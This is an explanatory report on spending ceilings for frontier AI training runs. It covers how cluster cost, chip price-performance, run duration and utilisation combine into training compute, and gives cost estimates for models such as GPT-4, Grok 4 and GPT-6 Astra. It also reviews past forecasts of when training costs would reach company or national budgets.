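# Spending Ceilings on Frontier AI Training Runs: Company Revenue, GDP and the Growth of Compute

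## What limits the money spent on a training run

Developers train an artificial intelligence model by passing very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and using a cluster of specialised chips to correct those numbers step by step until the network predicts the data well. A training run is one continuous use of a computing cluster to produce a model. A developer makes many runs on the way to a new product, most of them small, and the final run produces the model it releases. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, estimates that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The largest known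 run by mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate.

Developers want larger training runs because larger runs have so far produced better models fairly consistently. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Better chips explain some of the growth since 2010, but Epoch AI attributes most of it to higher spending. Compute can therefore keep growing at the same pace only if someone pays several times more each year.

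### From dollars to compute

The guidelines to the European Union's AI Act give a simple formula for training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model of that name, applies the formula to its own training. In one stage, 128 Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for 1,021,968 seconds (just under twelve days) at 85% utilisation. That stage used 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3's training.

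Money enters through the chips. The number of chips times the speed of each is the peak speed of the whole cluster, and that speed is also what the buyer paid for the cluster times its price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar of hardware. Substituting one for the other gives the identity on which the rest of the subject rests:

training compute = cluster cost × price-performance × run duration × utilisation

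Cluster cost here means acquisition cost, the price of buying the whole cluster used for the run. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or some 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, $1 billion of chips running for 100 days at half their peak speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that chips made up only about half of hardware costs, and the rest went on other server components and the network between servers, so the whole cluster would probably cost nearer $2 billion.

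### How the growth rates combine

A run's compute is the product of the four factors, so it grows by the product of their growth multiples. If cluster cost doubles in a year and price-performance rises by half, a run of the same length and utilisation uses 2 × 1.5 = 3 times the compute. The table lists recent estimates for each factor, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Basis |
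|---|---|---|
| Cluster acquisition cost | 2.5× (2.1–3.0) | 40 frontier models, late 2015 to 2023; Cottier and colleagues |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49× (1.36–1.66) | Chips sold 2023–2025; Epoch AI |
| Run duration | 1.4× (1.3–1.5) | Frontier language models since 2020; Epoch AI |
| Utilisation | about 1.1× (1.0–1.2) | 22 models; Epoch AI |
| Product of the four | about 5.7× | Arithmetic |
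| Training compute, estimated directly | 5× (4–6) | Frontier language models since 2020; Epoch AI |

"Frontier" models are those among the largest by training compute when released. The product is close to the direct estimate, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the rows cover different years and models. Price-performance in particular was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers turned to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Another decomposition by Epoch AI, which starts in 2018 and leaves out money, has the number of chips growing 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and run duration 1.53×. Those multiply to about 3.6×, against 4.2× for compute measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to models with some of these figures missing.

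Anyone who uses these rates has to watch for a trap in the word "cost". Many published figures refer to amortised cost, the part of the cluster's price, plus energy, that an analyst charges to one run according to how long the run uses the hardware. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as newer ones improve, at a continuous rate of about 32% a year. Leaving energy aside, their approximation is:

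amortised cost ≈ value of the cluster at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

A 100-day training run accounts for about 9% of the cluster's value, and a run twice as long accounts for twice as much. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million to acquire, while the amortised hardware and energy for its training cost an estimated $40 million.

Amortised cost therefore already includes duration. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, identifies the dashboard's headline rate for training costs, 3.5× a year, as the growth since 2020 in the amortised hardware and energy cost of the final run. The rate since 2016 is 2.4×. Dividing 3.5 by the 1.4× growth in duration leaves 2.5× for the cluster, which matches the table. Multiplying 3.5 by the growth in price-performance gives 5.2×, close to the observed growth of compute. Multiplying by the growth in duration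 as well would count duration twice and give 7.3×, overstating compute more than fivefold after five years.

Two of the four factors, utilisation and duration, cannot keep growing for long. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Duration has an economic limit, because a developer in the middle of a very long run is stuck with old algorithms and chips while better ones appear. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as cluster cost times price-performance, and developers have far more control over cluster cost than over price-performance.

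### What a payer can raise, what it will pay and what it can buy

The spending ceiling is the most that a payer is able and willing to spend on one training run or its cluster. The payer may be a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a government, or a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and data-centre owners, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Three things can limit this spending, and the lowest limit sets the ceiling.

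One limit is how much money the payer could raise. A company draws on its revenue, often quoted as a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), and on investors and lenders. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their clusters, so the purchase appears in another company's accounts as capital expenditure, or capex, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. The developer signs a compute commitment, a multi-year contract to buy computing capacity, often payable whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts let a company spend well above its current income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate constraint. The Information took the opposite view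 in an article on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calling capital the primary bottleneck. The disagreement may partly reflect who is borrowing. Broadcom and Google backed much of the debt for Anthropic's programme, and a smaller cloud company may have no supplier to do the same.

A company cannot spend all the money it raises on one training run. It also needs chips to serve customers, and its research compute has to cover experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. According to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final runs account for less than half of research and development compute spending.

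Willingness to pay is the sum a payer judges worth spending, which may be far less than the payer could raise. It depends on how much extra revenue a better model would bring, how soon competitors would match it, and what else the same chips could earn in the meantime. Arguments for a very high figure usually start from the potential gain. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investing trillions would make sense if AI could effectively replace human labour. But a single company would capture only part of that economy-wide gain, and its directors would have to believe in the outcome before they had the evidence.

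The remaining limit is how many chips and how much electricity suppliers can deliver in time. Epoch AI examined this limit in detail in the same 2024 study, which deliberately left out willingness to invest. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size the trend projected for 2030, would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI judged this feasible. It found that power would likely be the first factor to limit the size of runs, followed by chip manufacturing, while data and communication delays between chips would allow runs of at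 least similar size.

Money and physical supply affect each other, though. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so 6 gigawatts would need roughly $230 billion. Such a site also takes about two years to build, so a developer who wants one for a run in 2029 has to find backers by 2027. Scarcity raises prices before it stops anyone from buying, so developers who rent chips get less compute for the same budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) links a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips during 2026 to tight supply and to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

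### The time to a ceiling

Once a forecaster has a ceiling, the date at which the trend reaches it follows from compound growth. If a run costs *c* today and the cost grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *T* years it costs *c* × *g*ᵀ. Setting that equal to the ceiling and taking logarithms gives:

T = ln(ceiling / cost today) / ln(yearly growth of cost)

If a hypothetical run costs $1 billion today, the cost triples every year and the payer would spend at most $100 billion, the cost reaches that ceiling in ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. Being wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten, in either direction, moves the date by only 2.1 years. Growth of 2× a year instead of 3× moves it from 4.2 to 6.6 years. Analysts who disagree greatly about what a company could afford may therefore still give similar dates, while a modest disagreement about growth leads to very different ones.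 In an early Epoch AI forecast, from *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, costs grew only about 1.6× a year and so did not reach $233 billion until 2040.

A limit on what a company can pay for a cluster must be compared with the acquisition cost, which grows about 2.5× a year, and a limit on the amortised cost of a run with the amortised cost, which grows 3.5× a year. Mixing them can shift the estimated date when spending reaches the ceiling by years, because the acquisition cost is ten to a hundred times larger than the amortised cost.

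The formula also assumes that the ceiling stays fixed. If the ceiling rises by a factor *h* each year, for example because the payer's revenue is growing, the gap shrinks by a factor of *g*/*h* each year, and ln(*g*/*h*) replaces ln(*g*) in the denominator. In the invented case, spending would take 11.4 years to reach a ceiling that doubled every year and would never reach one that tripled.

### Two ways to forecast

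A bottom-up estimate works out a limit from what a particular payer could fund. A top-down extrapolation continues an observed trend in total spending or compute without asking who pays. Extrapolation has a respectable record. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of 4× a year, Epoch AI obtained 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the date of GPT-4's release almost three years later, half its estimate of the true figure. But a trend line has no built-in limit, and Epoch AI offered its rate of 4–5× a year only as a baseline that makes no allowance for bottlenecks. Bottom-up estimates do include a limit, but a payer's circumstances can change faster than the estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so a limit set at a fixed multiple of revenue would have risen fivefold in five months. Forecasters need both methods because each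 can be used to check the other's assumptions. For example, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3×. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held a fifth of that stock and kept growing at those relative rates, they would hold roughly four-fifths of it within five years. After that they could hardly grow faster than the total stock, and yearly investment in that stock is already almost 1% of world output.

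## What the largest training runs cost

Both kinds of forecast start from the cost of a large training run today. Developers rarely publish that figure, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. Cottier and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far. They studied 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and collected 142 historical prices for buying or renting AI chips. Later analysts have mostly used simpler versions of the same method.

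### Working out a cost from the hardware

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips times the hours they ran. If a developer does not disclose the size of its cluster and the length of the run, analysts estimate the training compute and divide it by the speed each chip probably achieved.

The analyst then needs the price of a chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. For Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A $15,000 chip therefore adds about $30,000 to the cost of a cluster. Google does not sell TPUs, the chips it designs for itself, so the researchers used a middle value of about $5,000 each, between the estimated manufacturing cost and the price of comparable Nvidia chips.

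The researchers then adjusted the hardware's value for its age. With depreciation of 32% a year, hardware that is a year old when training starts is worth 72% of its purchase price. They used that value and the chip-hours to calculate the amortised cost of the hardware, then added the cost of energy. To estimate the energy cost, they multiplied the hardware's rated power by the fraction it draws on average (about 75% for Nvidia chips), by 1.1 to 1.25 for cooling and power distribution, by the number of hours, and by the price of electricity. Across the frontier models, chips made up 44% of the resulting cost on average, other server components 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

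A quicker method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting the same chip from a cloud company. On average, it gave about twice the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues think this is an overestimate, because developers usually own their hardware or rent it on private terms. The two methods give similar growth rates, 2.4× a year for amortised cost and 2.5× for rental cost.

Neither method covers salaries. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the researchers estimated staff costs from the list of contributors on each paper. For most of these models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of a working year on the model, at a median of $330,000 a year for full-time work. Counting experiments as well as the final run, staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares,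 which take no cash from the training budget. Without the shares, staff costs fall to 19–33% of the total.

Estimates for single models are rough. For a model trained on Nvidia chips, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimated amortised cost, so for GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, it is $12 million to $160 million. Estimates of acquisition cost are more reliable, within about a factor of two, because they do not depend on how long the run lasted. The researchers could check their estimates for only two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, where the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the true cost was probably about $1.2 million, between the rental and amortised estimates.

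Growth rates are more reliable than the cost estimates themselves, since an error that affects all models equally leaves the slope unchanged. The first summary of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put growth at 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The later version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and both ranges are still cited. Leaving out Google's models, whose hardware prices are the least certain, raises the rate to about 3×. If costs grew 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they would reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027, and the researchers concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models by then.

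### GPT-4 at three prices

The same model can have very different price tags, all of them correct. Cottier and colleagues estimated three for GPT-4:

| Measure | GPT-4 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million | Value the hardware lost during the run, plus energy |
| Amortised hardware cost of development | $90 million | Value the hardware lost during the experiments and the final run |
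| Acquisition cost | $800 million | Buying the whole cluster |

A rough reconstruction explains the factor of twenty between the top and bottom rows. Suppose the cluster consisted of Nvidia A100 chips, which came out in May 2020, and began depreciating three months later. Suppose also that the run lasted about 100 days and ended in August 2022. The $800 million of hardware would have been worth about $460 million when training began, and the run would have used up 8.8% of that, or $40 million. The owner would still have had more than $400 million worth of hardware for other work.

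A developer can therefore pay for a run with a small fraction of the cluster's price if it rents from an owner who expects to rent the cluster out again afterwards. A developer that buys its cluster needs the full price before training starts.

### Estimates since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training cost from the cluster, using evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these three ranges gives a cost of roughly $390 million.

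Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million chip-hours. It based this on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $490 million. Amortised hardware plus power also came to $490 million, so halving a rental estimate does not always give the amortised cost.

Other well-known models cost far less. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reportedly cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published that figure in a correction after Anthropic contacted him, and added that future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

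Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run over time, using Epoch AI's amortised estimates in 2023 dollars. The record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth at the old trend of 2.4× a year would have taken it to about $740 million by then. Grok 4 was ahead of the trend when it came out, at $490 million against about $310 million, but the record then fell behind because no higher estimate followed for a year. Spending may have paused, but the chart includes only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, so missing data could produce the same picture.

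The highest figure so far is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost of the run between $500 million and $1 billion, assuming 100,000 chips, 90 to 120 days and $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is right, but the article does not name who made the estimate, and only the chip count has a known origin. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of about 100,000 or more, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips. The duration and the price look like standard assumptions. No earlier model's training cost needs to be added, because GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a previous model, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary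 of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Released | Estimated cost of final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Amortised; Cottier and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about $390 million | Rental; midpoints of ranges from Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | a few tens of millions | Anthropic's statement; Willison |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Rental and amortised; Epoch AI |
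| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $500 million to $1 billion | Rental, origin unknown; Infobae |

If the top of Astra's range is right, training runs reached a billion dollars a few months before the 2027 date in the 2024 projection. At the bottom of the range, the cost of the largest run would have to double within months to meet that projection.

No public cost estimate appears to exist for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's rival to Astra, or for the other flagship models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released in 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years, and outsiders cannot calculate a run's cost without figures for chips, hours or operations. The record is therefore a minimum, since a more expensive run could already have taken place. A run that produced no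 released model would be especially hard to detect.

### The final run within research compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured what share of research compute went to final training runs at three companies. They used Epoch AI's earlier figures for OpenAI. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the research spending that both companies disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

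| Company | Period | Research compute | Share of final runs | Final runs in dollars (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Because a company pays for a model's research some months before release, Denain and Wu compared each Chinese company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. Final runs here include both pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of data, and the post-training that refines it. For most models the researchers knew or could estimate only the number of operations, which they converted into dollars:

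cost = FLOP / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The product in brackets is the number of operations that one chip actually performs in an hour, so dividing by it gives chip-hours. For the peak speed they used 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is the speed of the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They assumed utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. The same run costs $12 million at 35% and $1.50, and $56 million at 15% and $3.

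Reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, uses chips less efficiently. The article gives two ranges for chip utilisation during this stage, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the middle of each range, the stage costs about three times as much with the appendix's figures as with the main text's.

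The error bars come from 50,000 simulated cases with randomly drawn utilisation, price and, where a developer had not disclosed enough, training compute. In each case, Denain and Wu applied the same utilisation and price to all models because they reasoned that these reflect market conditions. Errors in them therefore do not average out across models, and the intervals stay wide. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 alone could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is too low as a corrected figure because the research spending still includes the work on Hailuo. The evidence that MiniMax differs from the other two companies is therefore weak, but the finding that final runs took less than half of the spending at all three seems reliable.

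The denominator of OpenAI's figure is also uncertain. It comes from documents investors received in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Three years would make the total $6 billion and the share 8%.

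These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of all operations is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. Z.ai's share is instead biased upward, because its disclosed figure covers only computing services bought from others and omits the hardware it owns or leases.

A share near 10% is below the 25% to 83% implied by Cottier and colleagues, who assume that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. They based that assumption largely on individual projects such as GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT-175B, whereas a company's whole budget also pays for research towards later models and for models it never releases. The lower share is therefore the better one for estimates that start from a company's total budget, as most estimates of a ceiling do.

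Developers also choose what share of their research compute goes to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a flagship model whose final run was smaller than its predecessor's, even though OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training, which OpenAI had not yet learned to scale up, and to strong pressure to release soon. It expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could in principle triple its largest run without spending more, by running fewer experiments. If cluster costs kept growing at their historical rate, that would postpone a spending ceiling by little more than a year.

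Companies behind the leaders might be able to develop models more cheaply. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower can skip much of the exploration by learning which ideas work from publications or from the output of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

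### How long a run can last

A developer can also spend more on a run by using the same cluster for longer. Epoch AI estimates that run duration has grown 1.4× per year, based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest when released. It attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

The argument for a limit near nine months is about the value of waiting. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model *T* years from now and has a fixed sum for chips. If it waits *t* years before starting, its chips and algorithms will be better by a factor of *e*^(*gt*), where *g* is their combined rate of progress, but only *T* − *t* years remain for training. The useful work done by the deadline is proportional to:

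*e*^(*gt*) × (*T* − *t*)

This is largest when *T* − *t* = 1/*g*, where its derivative with respect to *t* is zero. If the run would last longer than 1/*g*, the developer does better to start later. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and 1/*g* is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

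Most of that uncertainty comes from the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at 2× to 6× a year. At 6×, the longest sensible run would last less than six months. Budgets also grow while a developer waits, and counting growth of 2.5× a year in cluster spending would lower the limit to about five months. Epoch AI leaves this growth out because it believes engineers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. The argument also assumes smooth progress, although chips improve in jumps.

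The largest recent runs seem to have ended well before this limit. For frontier runs to reach 8.6 months in May 2027 while growing 1.4× a year, they would need to have lasted about seven months in autumn 2026. GPT-4's run took roughly 100 days in 2022, and the unsourced estimate for Astra is 90 to 120 days. Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model numbers assumed that run length would grow more slowly than its own trend. It started from 100 days, let the median grow by only about 13% a year, and included a low case with no growth, because competition pushes developers to release often.

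If the largest runs stay near 100 days, their amortised cost will grow no faster than the price of the cluster, about 2.5× a year instead of 3.5×. A developer that could not afford a larger cluster could still lengthen its run once, from 100 days to 8.6 months, and get 2.6 times the compute from the same hardware.

### Amodei's billion-dollar runs

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and that runs could reach $10 billion within the following two years. Cottier and colleagues took the $1 billion to be an amortised cost and noted that it was ahead of the historical trend.

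Read that way, the prediction looks wrong given the public evidence. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 for about $390 million, and its final runs for all of that year's models cost around $500 million in total. Two years later, the top estimate for Astra was $1 billion. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten months after the interview, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

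Amodei's prediction is much more accurate as a statement about the price of clusters. Epoch AI puts an H100 with its share of servers and network at $24,000 to $48,000, so GPT-4.5's cluster would have cost about $2 billion to buy. By May 2025 developers were building clusters that cost on the order of $10 billion. Infobae's power estimate for a successor to Astra four times as large implies about 0.3 gigawatts for Astra's own chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for data centres, a site for those chips would cost about $11 billion. Spending on clusters therefore did reach the amounts Amodei named, at about the time he predicted, but the training runs themselves used up only a small part of the money.

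## Calculating when rising costs meet a fixed budget

Since 2018 several researchers have chosen a spending ceiling, estimated what the largest training run cost and how fast that cost was growing, and calculated when the cost would reach the ceiling. Some of their dates have now passed and can be compared with what happened.

### Carey's 2018 calculation

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford this growth. He needed the growth rate of costs, the cost of the largest experiment so far, and the most anyone would spend on one.

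Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in about 0.97 years. The price of computation was falling much more slowly, tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at roughly $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. At the public rental price of Google's chips, the final run alone would have cost $35 million. Carey thought Google's internal costs were about a tenth of the public price, which put the final run at about $3 million and the whole project at $3 million to $10 million.

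He set the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. For the US government he used $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, close to the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The time to each ceiling is then:

T = (years per tenfold rise) × log₁₀(ceiling / cost today)

| Payer | Ceiling | Tenfold rises from $10 million | Years, at 1.13 per rise | Years, at 1.39 per rise |
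|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest companies | $20 billion | 3.30 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.30 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

Carey rounded these to 3.5–4.5 years and 5–6 years. Counting from July 2018, companies would reach their spending limits between early 2022 and early 2023, and the government between mid-2023 and mid-2024. New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, giving him an outer limit of about ten years. For the trend to last much longer than that, economic output would have to start growing tenfold a year.

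Carey's footnote mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold cost rises in a year, when it is the number of years one tenfold rise takes. Correcting this gives a tenfold rise every 1.05 to 1.28 years, so companies reach their ceiling after 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government after 4.5 to 5.5. The dates move by six months at most, because costs were growing so fast that the rest of the calculation had little effect on them.

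Carey also used his numbers to check a prediction by Greg Brockman, who had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware. Carey called this bold. He estimated that private organisations would have dropped out before then, and that the government could have kept pace for only about another year.

### Why the trend stopped early

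Costs fell behind the trend almost at once. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $1.5 million and that no run cost more for about four years, until Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model Nvidia helped build, cost $2.1 million. By mid-2022, when the trend would have put company spending near $20 billion, the most expensive run was Google's Minerva, at $3.3 million. GPT-4's run later that year cost about $40 million, a five-hundredth of the company ceiling. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, put the cost of training a single frontier model at nearly $200 million in 2024, about a thousandth of Carey's ceiling for the government.

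None of this contradicts Carey, who called his figures upper bounds and wrote that the trend might stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected. His main conclusion, that the trend could not last beyond 3.5 to 10 years, was correct. But a company ceiling of $1 billion or $1 trillion would have held up as well, because spending never came near any of these sums. The outcome is therefore not evidence for or against $20 billion as the right limit for a company. It does show that the time to a ceiling can be a poor forecast of when growth will slow. Developers stopped multiplying their spending long before they ran out of money, for reasons the calculation does not include.

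The error was in the growth rate. OpenAI's trend ended at AlphaGo Zero, whose cost Epoch AI puts at about 5,000 times (3.7 orders of magnitude above) the average for notable models at the time. Ending at such a high outlier made the trend steeper. In Epoch AI's own sample of 25 large-scale models, which starts in October 2015, the AlphaGo programs come near the beginning and instead flatten the trend to about 1.6× a year.

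Carey's assumption about prices proved more accurate. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $3 million, a dollar bought about 19 times as many operations in Grok 4's run nearly eight years later. That is a tenfold improvement roughly every six years, inside his range of 4 to 12 years. On his trend, a company would have reached the $20 billion ceiling in 2022 with a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Grok 4's prices, a run of that size would cost about $1.1 billion. The largest known run in mid-2026 was half as large.

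*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 reply to Carey, shows how soon there were grounds for doubt. The writer noted that AlphaGo Zero dated from October 2017 and calculated that, if the trend had continued since then, companies would reach their limit in about two and a half years and a project in late 2019 would cost around $700 million. The writer suspected that companies had already left the trend, because money for larger experiments would have to come out of other research, though a footnote acknowledged that Amazon and Google were still raising their total research budgets. Companies had indeed left the trend, but the calculated dates proved wrong.

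### Lohn and Musser, Heim, and the whole of US GDP

Four years after OpenAI's analysis, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), by two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended its trend to the point where one training run would cost more than annual US GDP. They used a slightly shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5× a year.

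Lohn and Musser first assumed that the price of computation would stay constant. Renting Google's TPU chips cost about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the work that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). GPT-3 needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost $1.65 million if the chips always ran at full speed, though they thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate. On the trend line, a model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. US GDP is about 16 doublings above that, which take roughly four and a half years at 3.4 months each, so the projected cost passed GDP in June 2026.

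They then assumed that the price of compute would fall. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the crossing moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Cheaper chips delayed the crossing so little because the trend required compute to double three and a half times a year, while compute per dollar went through only half a doubling a year under the more optimistic assumption.

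Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, and perhaps already had, not that anyone would spend a year's GDP on a model. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend line predicted for its release date, and the trillion-parameter model Nvidia's researchers outlined in 2021 would have been about a year behind. They were right that the trend would break. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, roughly one-eightieth of what the trend line predicted for that date. In September 2026, three months after the first of the crossing dates, the highest cost estimate for GPT-6 Astra was $1 billion.

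They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and researchers to turn to specific applications. Algorithms did improve quickly, but training compute for the leading language models also kept growing about fivefold a year. The slowdown from 11.5× to 5× a year was a clear break in the trend, but it did not end scaling, and developers still pay several times more every few years.

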